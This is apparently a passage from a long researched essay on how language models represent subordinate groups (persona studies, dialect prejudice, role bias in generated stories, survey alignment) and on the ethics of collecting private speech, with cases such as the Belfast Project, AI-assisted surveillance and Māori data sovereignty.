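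The question about life in the group gave 24 comparisons for each group, one for each of six measures on each of four models. The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of these comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group. The models were closer to outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for white people.

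White people were the most misrepresented group on the first question, so the error is not simply greater for subordinate groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that it depends on who mentions a group by name. White people seldom remark that they are white, so text about "white people" often comes from others. Sighted people also write a good deal about blind people. Most writers never state which group they belong to, so a model has few passages that link a group's name to the words of its members.

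This study is close to a direct test of whether models miss a group's own view, because it includes answers from both members and outsiders. A study that compared models only with members could find errors but could not show that they resembled outsiders' errors. However, the members were paid $12 an hour to write for researchers they did not know. They had little to fear, but they still chose what to tell the researchers.

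The models and the outsiders were also both asked to imagine being someone else. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. A sighted volunteer might do the same, but a blind person asked about immigration has no particular reason to mention her eyesight. Some of the resemblance between the models' answers and the outsiders' may therefore come from the instruction rather than the training text.

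When the researchers replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" in the instruction with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. People sign their writing with names rather than labels, so a name may lead a model to draw more on what members of the group have written. Using names made less difference for white people.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings. When asked about being non-binary, models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that he used both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's word choice more random made its answers incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

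Wang and colleagues blame this narrowness on training that rewards models for predicting likely text, and expect it to persist in newer models. But a model that predicted text perfectly would produce unusual answers as often as people write them. If 30 per cent of non-binary writers gave a certain account of their lives, 30 per cent of the model's answers would too. All four models had been further trained to hold conversations, and this may have narrowed their answers more than learning to predict text did. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a review of such studies, says the lack of variety is a particular problem in models trained to follow instructions.

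### How models respond to a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests what language models associate with African American English when nobody mentions race. The study adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. Here, a model receives a tweet such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or its equivalent in standard English. The researchers then compare the probabilities the model gives to words that could describe the writer. If "lazy" is more probable after the first tweet than after the standard English version, the model associates laziness with African American English.

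They tested 12 versions of five models on 2,019 matched pairs of tweets and on unmatched tweets in each dialect. They compared the results with four studies, from 1933 to 2012, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe African Americans. The table gives the five strongest associations in two of those studies and in GPT-4.

| Source | Strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
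| Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked openly about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given tweets in the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The dialect also affected the models' decisions about hypothetical people. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants when the only evidence was a text in African American English, and 62.1 per cent when the text was in standard English. For people who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tests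 with Appalachian English and garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' associations with the dialect are more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. The comparison is uneven because the human participants were openly describing a racial group while the models were responding to a dialect, and nobody measured how Americans in 1933 would have reacted to the same tweets.

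The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, to see the effect of human feedback. In this kind of training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. When the question named African Americans, the favourability of the adjectives for them rose from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. For the dialect, it went from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

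Later studies found the same prejudice in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 35 pairs of short texts that differed only in dialect. When the text was in African American English, the models were on average 18 percentage points less likely to call the writer intelligent, 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable and 15 points more likely to find anger in the text. But when a typical Black name replaced a typical white one in a text, all 19 models were slightly more likely to call the person hireable.

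The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than the gap for intelligence, because a model's answers could accurately reflect how employers tend to judge informal grammar. Törnberg built the texts from a list of the dialect's features, and real writing may contain fewer of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the tweets separately or in pairs, and found more bias when the models compared the two versions. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to judgements about housing and to Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They concluded that both the race and the prestige associated with a variety of English affected the models' judgements.

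### Whether this is the hidden transcript of the powerful

Hofmann and colleagues compare the models with white Americans who report favourable attitudes to Black people in surveys but act differently, for example in where they choose to live. In Scott's terms, the models would have learned both the public and the hidden transcript of a dominant group.

But many white Americans stated these stereotypes openly in the 1930s, so the models may reproduce an old public transcript that later became unacceptable, and not only what white people said among themselves. Hofmann and colleagues also mention mocking imitations of the dialect, which people post publicly. Some of the prejudice probably comes from private talk, such as leaked messages, but the experiments can't show how much.

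A language model has no equivalent of the private company in which people speak more freely. Raters can easily see an insult to Black people in a model's answer, but they can't see that the model gives "lazy" a slightly higher probability after certain tweets. Törnberg similarly suggests that developers corrected name-based hiring bias because auditors could easily test for it.

These experiments reveal outsiders' opinions of Black Americans, not what Black Americans value. They still matter to anyone who uses a model to read what less powerful people have written. If two workers make the same complaint about their pay, a model is more likely to label the complaint written in African American English as angry. A researcher who used such labels to compare the workers' feelings would find a difference that the model had created.

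### Who gives help and who receives it

Stories generated by language models show which people the models place in subordinate roles when the prompt doesn't specify them. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short stories from five models in 2023. Half the prompts described a neutral scene, such as a student who excels in science. The others added a second, weaker character, such as a struggling student whom an "American star student" mentors. The researchers estimated characters' races from their first names, using the self-reported races of voters with the same names.

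In the neutral stories, 71 to 84 per cent of characters were white, depending on the model and the setting. Other groups were underrepresented relative to their share of the population. The table shows how often five names occurred in the stories about students.

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
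| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |

In 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling student, about 18 per cent of the struggling students were named Maria, compared with 0.5 per cent of the stars. In one story, Maria has just moved from Mexico, and John helps her with her Spanish.

Shieh and colleagues also give much larger ratios, some above 1,000, but these are unstable. Their later summary, *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2025), reports that Claude gave the name Juan to 1,380 struggling students and one star student. If it had named two more star students Juan, the ratio would have fallen from 1,380 to 460.

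In the original stories, characters with a foreign nationality were in the weaker role 8,919 times and in the stronger one 145 times. The prompts may have encouraged this pattern, because they called the stronger character American and didn't specify the other's nationality. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* by having GPT-4.1 Nano write 292,500 new stories in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn.

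When the stronger character was from the United States, the weaker one had another nationality in 21 of 1,500 stories, or 1.4 per cent. For all the other countries together, the figure was 151 of 291,000, or about 0.05 per cent. The models therefore associate American helpers in particular with foreigners who need help, rather than simply making the weaker character foreign whenever the prompt gives the stronger one a nationality. This association can't explain the results for Jamal, a common name among Black Americans. Jamal was a client or other weaker character in 154 of the workplace stories and a stronger character in only one.

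In the examples that both papers print, the person who receives help is usually grateful. Juan appreciates Sara's kindness, and Jamal is amazed at how hard his social worker fights for him. A helper would hear such thanks whether or not they were sincere, and the stories do not show what Jamal tells his family about her. The 100-word limit left little room for that, but a model could have used those words to tell the story from Jamal's side.

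### Comparing models with surveys

Opinion surveys let researchers compare models with thousands of people. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) recounts how Santurkar and colleagues made a test from Pew Research Center survey questions in 2023 and found that models' answers over-represented some groups and under-represented others. How well the answers matched people's views varied by education, religion and income. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, OpenAI's models trained to follow instructions agreed best with the kinds of people who had rated their answers. Durmus and colleagues found around the same time that models' answers were closer to the opinions of people in Western countries.

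Recent studies still find differences between groups, but not always the same ones. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and Americans to judge what is reasonable, as a court might. The models' judgements were closer to those of men, white people, graduates and people over 45 than to those of everyone else. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with a European survey. The models agreed slightly more with women than with men, less than average with unemployed people and immigrants from outside the West, and least with Muslims.

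The European study also found that people who spent the most time online agreed with the models more than average, perhaps because they had written more of the training text. But people who spent little or no time online also agreed more than average, which this explanation does not predict. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily between models and topics. Models therefore do not always side with the powerful.

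Surveys are also partly a public transcript, as list experiments and the interviews with former slaves suggest. Suppose that 80 per cent of tenants tell a pollster they support their landlord, but only 60 per cent really do. If models are scored against the survey, one that answers 80 per cent would be marked correct, while one that gives the true figure would appear to be wrong by 20 points. A close match with a survey therefore shows that a model can reproduce what a group tells pollsters.

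### What models can produce when asked differently

A defender of language models could object that most of these tests measure what a model does by default. Training corpora include memoirs by former slaves, novels, ethnographies and discussions of Scott's own work. A model might therefore have learned a great deal about how people conceal their opinions, but not use that knowledge when someone asks it for a short story or tells it to speak as a Black woman.

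Good evidence supports part of this. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two ways of predicting a group's political opinions: having the model answer as each of many individual members, and asking it directly what share of the group would give each answer. Asking directly generally worked better, but it led the models to underestimate agreement within a group, whereas they usually overestimate it. *Speak vs. Know* examines cases where a model's stated estimate of a group's most common answer differs from the answer it favours when responding for that group.

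*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) gives an example of such a conflict. A man born in the 1970s, with a middle level of education, had agreed in a survey that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model given his details answered that he would strongly disagree, "despite past societal norms favoring boys". One wrong guess proves little, since the man's details did not determine his opinion, but the explanation shows that the model had relevant information about the view he held.

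Knowing that people conceal their opinions is different from knowing what a particular group conceals. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict how people's statements to a superior will differ from what the same people tell their friends.

### Absent, outweighed or trained out

The remedy for a model that misses a group's view depends on whether that view is absent from its training text, outweighed there by what others wrote, or suppressed by later training.

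If later training suppressed a view, that view should appear more readily in the model's output before that training than after. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 shows that feedback can greatly change a model's answers about a group while leaving other associations in place. But in that case the feedback removed open insults, not the opinions of Black people.

Other findings suggest that suppression can also affect what members of a group say. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, tended to score standard English higher than African American English. In the Swedish and English generated stories examined in Devinney, Björklund and Björklund's *We Don’t Talk About That*, models treated dominant identities as the default and sometimes treated talk of identity as inappropriate. Less powerful people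 also hold opinions that raters may dislike, such as that man's view of university, and a model trained to please them may stop attributing those opinions to anyone.

Later training can't be the only cause, since Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers also tended to resemble those of outsiders. If a group's own view is present but outweighed, a better prompt should bring some of it out. Using names instead of a label did this for Black Americans, and examples of use helped models define the slang of closed forums. Changing a label to a name adds no information about what Black people think, so the best-supported explanation for much of what Wang and colleagues found is that the group's own view was present but outweighed.

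If a view is absent from the training data, no prompt can recover it, though a model may guess it from similar cases. *AlignSurvey* (2025) found that general-purpose models did worse at predicting the attitudes of people over 75, rural residents and people on low incomes. Further training on survey data narrowed the gap. The survey data may have supplied missing opinions, or may only have increased the weight the models gave to opinions they had already learned.

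The tests in this section can't detect most of what the training corpora leave out, because they compare models' output with answers that people were willing to give a researcher. The evidence for these gaps comes mainly from the corpora, which don't include private messages or unrecorded talk.

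## Whether hidden speech should be collected

Researchers and companies could fill some of these gaps by recording private conversations or persuading people to hand over their messages. Subordinate people have often had good reasons to prevent this, and scholars disagree about whether anyone should attempt it even when the people involved consent.

### What surnames did for tax collectors

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott described the premodern state as "partially blind" (quoted in Nat Eliason's notes on the book). It knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or identity. States gradually corrected this with permanent surnames, standard weights and land surveys. Scott called the result legibility. Its purpose, in his words, was "to arrange the population in ways that simplified the classic state functions", such as taxation and conscription (quoted in Understanding Society's *High modernism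 and expert knowledge*, 2010).

One of Scott's examples is the Philippines, where in 1849 the Spanish governor ordered everyone to take a permanent surname. Many Filipinos had no surname or had changed theirs, so an official with a list of taxpayers could not always tell whether a man had paid, moved or taken another name. Local officials gave out surnames from a printed catalogue. Once a man and his children had the same fixed name, a clerk could match one list with another and find whoever owed tax.

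A searchable archive of private talk could make opinions legible in the same way. A landlord who suspects that some tenants resent the rent can do little to punish them until he knows which ones. Audra Simpson, a Mohawk anthropologist from Kahnawake in southern Quebec, links her discipline to this kind of rule in *Consent's Revenge*. Early ethnographers sorted colonised peoples into grids and kinship charts, which made them seem orderly and "ultimately (it was thought) governable".

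States also taxed people they knew little about. In colonial Vietnam, Scott wrote, the authorities charged each village a head tax based on its presumed population. If the tax was not paid, the police auctioned whatever they could seize, including water buffaloes and furniture. A villager who was not listed on any register could therefore lose his property because his neighbours had not paid.

### The Belfast Project

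Boston College began the Belfast Project in 2001. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ruling reopens old 'Troubles' in Northern Ireland* describes its aim as an oral history of the Northern Ireland conflict, told by participants on all sides. The journalist Ed Moloney directed it, and Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed other republicans. Moloney and McIntyre's lawyer later told an appeals court that promises of confidentiality had made the project possible, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

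Courthouse News reports that the project guaranteed confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows". Moloney and McIntyre maintained that the form the interviewees signed did not mention this limit.

In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the college on behalf of the British government, under a treaty between the two countries. Police in Northern Ireland were investigating the death of Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten. The IRA had abducted and killed her in 1972 because it suspected her of informing. The first subpoena covered the interviews of Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, both former IRA members. The second covered every interview with information about McConville's abduction and death.

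The college handed over Hughes's interviews because he had died, but it fought to protect Price's, according to Courthouse News. The trial judge examined the material privately and ordered the college to produce it. Moloney and McIntyre tried to join the case, failed, and sued separately. In July 2012 an appeals court ruled against them. The Reporters Committee explains that the court relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, the 1972 Supreme Court decision that reporters have no constitutional right to withhold their sources from a grand jury.

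The college did better in its own appeal in 2013. The court held that the judge should not have ordered the release of several interviews that had no bearing on McConville's death, though Letters Blogatory's *Belfast Project* points out that outsiders could not assess this because the interviews remained sealed. According to The Heights, the college's student newspaper, the college had to release only 11 of the 85 tapes.

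In 2014 prosecutors in Northern Ireland charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, with encouraging the murder. They alleged that he was the interviewee identified in the archive only as "Z". Bell had developed dementia by 2019, so the court examined the facts without a full criminal trial. The judge excluded the recordings as unreliable, reasoning that a man who expected his words to stay secret was free to lie, exaggerate and blame others as well as to tell the truth. The jury cleared Bell. Police also questioned Gerry Adams, then president of Sinn Féin, for four days in 2014. He denied any involvement, and prosecutors never charged him.

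The interviews therefore exposed people to arrest without providing evidence that a court would accept. But the interviewees were not the weakest people involved, since IRA members had power over their neighbours. McConville was killed as an alleged informer, and her children had a strong claim to whatever the tapes contained about her death. The clearest lesson is that the college could not promise that no court would ask for the recordings, because it held them and could play them.

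Frederick Douglass avoided a similar danger by leaving information out. His first autobiography, published in 1845, does not explain how he escaped, because slaveholders could have used the details to stop others. He published the full story in 1881, long after slavery had ended.

### Searching for dissent with language models

The volume of ordinary talk used to give people some protection. Someone reading 300 messages an hour would need nearly two years of full-time work to read a million. A language model can sort a million messages far more quickly and look for complaints that contain no forbidden word.

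In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 texts for a language model to check for politically sensitive content. One was a complaint about police officers who extorted money from business owners. Another used the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter," which can refer to a leader's loss of power. Nobody established who had built the system.

OpenAI described related cases in two reports that year on the misuse of its models. In February it said it had banned accounts whose users, probably in China, had used ChatGPT to help write and promote software for monitoring social media. The users claimed the software sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October it described a user who wanted help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI's reports are good evidence that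 people wanted such tools, but weaker evidence that they worked.

Employers have similar motives. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency had heard that Elon Musk's government team was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to him or President Trump. The agency denied it.

Surveillance can do harm even when nobody is arrested or dismissed. If hotel cleaners discover that their employer reads their group chat, they may stop complaining there and lose the place where they worked out together what the employer owed them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading them was legal.

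The collector also loses something, because cleaners who know he is reading will start writing with him in mind, and he will end up with more of the public transcript. He could avoid this by collecting their messages secretly, but then they would have no chance to refuse.

### When the recorder is off

Simpson's *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007) describes interviews she conducted in her own community, Kahnawake, about who counted as a member. Canadian law had taken Indian status from women who married non-Indian men, while men who married non-Indian women kept theirs and passed it to their wives. Canada later restored the women's status, but Kahnawake's elected council had drawn up its own rule, based on ancestry. The council also printed a newspaper notice naming residents who had non-native people living with them.

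One man told Simpson that he was a citizen of Kahnawake but not on its membership list, although he had lived there all his life. When she asked about the law that had restored women's status, he kept answering that "no one seems to know" about it. Simpson knew his family's situation and knew that people in Kahnawake talked about such things all the time, so she took him to mean that they both knew and should leave it there. Other people told her to turn off the recorder.

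A program extracting opinions from this transcript would probably report that the man knew little about the law. It would record his words accurately, but their meaning depended on what he and Simpson had in common.

Simpson did not publish the details of his situation. She asked herself what she was revealing, who would benefit and whether she could still go home afterwards. She stopped where publication would cause harm or weaken the influence scholars from Kahnawake had gained over how others portray their people.

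That second reason is harder to defend. Ortner's 1995 article used the phrase "ethnographic refusal" to criticize scholars who leave out conflict within a subordinate group, and Simpson later made it the name of a method. The man thought the membership rule was unfair, so a scholar who left out his complaint to protect the community's reputation would have sided with the council against him. Simpson printed the complaint but withheld the family details that could have hurt him, which is easier to justify than withholding his opinion.

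### Glissant's right to opacity

The Martinican poet and philosopher Édouard Glissant questioned the wish to understand other people completely. *For Opacity*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Poetics of Relation*, argues that in Western thought, understanding a person means measuring him on a scale, and that even someone who tolerates differences relates them to his own norm. Glissant compared this kind of understanding to grabbing things with one's hands and bringing them back to oneself.

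He demanded a "right to opacity", a right not to be reduced in this way. He did not want people to shut themselves off, and he thought they could feel solidarity with others, or build something with them, without grasping them. A program that rated all cleaners' messages from 1 to 5 for resentment would violate this right even if their managers never saw the scores.

Glissant claimed the right to opacity "for everyone", which is a problem because powerful people could use it too. The writer Arturo Desimone asks whether it would also suit the bankers who hide money on Caribbean islands near Martinique. A landlord could invoke it to keep his letters to his steward private. Defenders can answer that the right should be stronger for people whom exposure could ruin, but Glissant does not say this in his chapter.

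The philosopher Benjamin Davis (2019), in *The Politics of Édouard Glissant's Right to Opacity*, interprets opacity as something people achieve politically rather than a protection they already have. This makes the idea more useful because it draws attention to who can keep a secret, but it does not settle whether an archivist should accept a particular tape.

### Who gains from other people's stories

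In their 2014 chapter *R-Words*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that researchers should scrutinize power closely but often leave less powerful people's stories alone. They object that scholars build careers on these stories while the people who tell them gain little.

One of their examples is the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon whose members gave a researcher at Arizona State University permission to use their blood to study diabetes. She and her students also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's geographic origins, and some of the results contradicted the Havasupai's account of their claim to the land. Researchers published more than two dozen papers based on the samples and earned doctorates and promotions. The tribe eventually won a settlement from the university.

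Tuck and Yang think a signed consent form would not solve the problem, because it lets one person sign for knowledge that belongs to a group. A grandmother's story may reveal as much about her cousins as about her. But Douglass did not need the consent of everyone he had known in Maryland to publish his life, and if a group can veto its members' stories, its leaders can silence a member who wants to complain about them.

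They also argue that scholars mostly invite marginalised people to talk about pain. Yang taught writing to Southeast Asian refugee students, who told him they were often encouraged to write stories that presented refugees as victims. Teachers considered such stories authentic. A collection of these essays could be entirely truthful and still greatly overstate how much of their lives the students spent suffering.

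Tuck and Yang write that they "are not arguing for silence". They want people to pass stories on appropriately, especially to those they love, and they list other ways to make a case in public, such as letters, art and open houses. They therefore object to particular collectors and uses, and their argument allows a group to keep its own record.

### What people lose by staying out of the data

When official data omit people, services may miss them too. New Zealand's 2018 census missed 16 per cent of the population and nearly a third of Māori, the country's Indigenous people, as Tahu Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*. The statistics office filled many of the gaps from other government records. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used small-area Māori vaccination rates on a data platform called Te Whata to decide where to send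 their vaccination teams.

This supports a common criticism of Scott, that he exaggerated what people lose by becoming legible and paid too little attention to what states provide. The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) argued that a state needs detailed knowledge of its citizens to collect taxes and provide public goods. Scott recognised that a government needs similar information to vaccinate people as to conscript them. But most of his best-known cases are failures such as planned cities and forced villages, so his book is a poor guide to how often such schemes succeed.

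The criticism is stronger for facts than for opinions. A vaccination team needs to know where people live and who has been vaccinated. It does not need a record of what they say about the government in private, though such talk might explain why some of them stay away. Similarly, a speech recogniser can be trained on radio broadcasts and people reading aloud, without recordings of private conversation.

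Private talk matters more when the question is what people want. Language models already describe less powerful groups largely as outsiders see them, and a group that withholds its own account does not stop this. In the Otago Daily Times article *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*, an adviser to New Zealand's Human Rights Commission says one risk for some communities is being "just not there" in the data. The commission's report also warns of the misuse of Māori data.

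Māori speech entered commercial models without an agreement. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to Rina Chandran's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (2023). In a post that Simon Willison (2023) quoted, the developers of Papa Reo, a Māori language project, asked who had given OpenAI access to the data and the right to make something new from it.

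Taking the data did not ensure that companies treated the language well either. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), the writer Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes complains that large technology companies reduce tribal dialects to one standard Māori. Her complaint gives Māori a reason to supply better recordings, but also a reason not to trust the companies with them.

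Some people want a record badly enough to accept the risks. The former slaves who described their owners' cruelty to John B. Cade's students wanted others to know about it, or at least did not mind. If everyone had refused, historians would depend even more on what the owners wrote.

### Te Hiku Media and the CARE principles

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and activists, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). The alliance wrote them to complement the FAIR principles, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A tribe's recordings may meet all the FAIR principles even if the tribe has no say in how others use them.

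The CARE principles directly address the objection about profit, and the principle of authority to control also lets a community explain what its words mean or withhold some of them. But no court enforces the principles, and they work best for a people with recognised institutions. Hotel cleaners employed by a dozen agencies, for example, have no council that could exercise authority over their messages.

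Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five tribes in New Zealand's far north, put similar ideas into a contract. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, it trained its models on about 1,000 hours of Māori speech contributed with consent, and the contributors keep ownership. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech. A small organisation therefore built a useful tool without giving its archive away.

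Anyone who wants to connect software to Te Hiku Media's language tools must sign a binding agreement. Kukutai writes that Te Hiku's licence prohibits uses including surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that Te Hiku did not make everything public because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open data, so opening it would mainly help others. Te Hiku also refused companies' offers to buy the data. Ivana Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku as saying that the companies wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

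The licence is a strong answer to the objection about profit and a partial answer to the one about surveillance, but it binds only those who sign it. It could not stop OpenAI from using Māori speech found elsewhere on the web. Much of Te Hiku's archive is radio broadcasts, so its success does not show that people would contribute private conversations on the same terms.

The Māori technologist Karaitiana Taiuru disputed the idea that only outsiders exploit the language. On his blog he pointed to Māori who charge for an online dictionary or keep the new terms they have coined to themselves. He later proposed five further licences based on Te Hiku's. In November 2026 he presented a specification for AI developers with 80 mandatory requirements, which Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026) describes. It sorts data into three classes:

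- *Noa* data may go into an AI system.
- *Tapu* data may go in only after consultation with its guardians.
- *Rāhui* data is too sacred for any AI system and must stay offline.

A developer who follows this scheme has to ask about each kind of data separately, so a community can share its weather vocabulary without handing over its genealogies. The specification is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

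### Protest posts

The project Documenting the Now grew out of the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, where a police officer killed Michael Brown, a black teenager, in August 2014. Archivists collected about 13 million tweets from the following weeks. They wanted to preserve the protesters' own account, but the same tweets could help the police identify people. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that the company Geofeedia had been selling the police a service for tracking protesters' posts.

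In a 2018 paper on the ethics of archiving social movements, the project's Bergis Jules, Ed Summers and Vernon Mitchell advised archivists to work with the communities they document and to seek material that requires permission, not only what they can copy from the web. They also wanted archivists to follow a platform's terms only when those terms fit the community's values. Working with communities helps preserve meaning, because a protester can explain a joke or a reference that an archivist would miss.

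To reduce exposure, the project shared the tweets' ID numbers instead of their text. Other researchers could use the numbers to download the tweets from Twitter, except any that users had deleted. A protester who regretted a post could therefore delete it to keep it out of later copies, but it would remain in the original collection and in any copy the police had already made.

The method also depended on Twitter, which ended free access for researchers in 2023. This made the numbers much less useful to anyone who could not pay.

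### Archives their hosts cannot read

Some communities attach conditions to recordings that others hold. The Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, have added labels to wax cylinder recordings made in 1890 and held in the Library of Congress. The labels explain where the recordings came from and how the community wants others to use them. Kukutai notes that such labels are not legally enforceable, so they mainly help institutions that already want to respect the community's wishes. The labels restore some of the lost meaning, but they would not have stopped a subpoena like the one in Boston.

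Encryption offers more protection against a demand made to the host. Āhau, a Māori technology company, provides software that families use to record their ancestry and stories. The families hold the encrypted data on their own devices or on a computer belonging to their kinship group, and the company has no copy. RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) describes a larger network, Te Pā Tūwatawata, where only the group that deposits data has the keys to read it.

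If Boston College had stored its interviews this way, with the interviewees holding the keys, it could have given the court only unreadable files. A court might still have ordered Price to unlock hers, and historians would have lost Hughes's account if he had died without leaving anyone his key. A locked archive is also of no use to a language model until the archive's owners open some of it.

The people who control access to an archive may not be those with the most to fear from its use. In Kahnawake, the council that would have been an obvious choice to look after a community archive also printed residents' names in the newspaper. The man missing from its membership list might have preferred to leave his story with Simpson.
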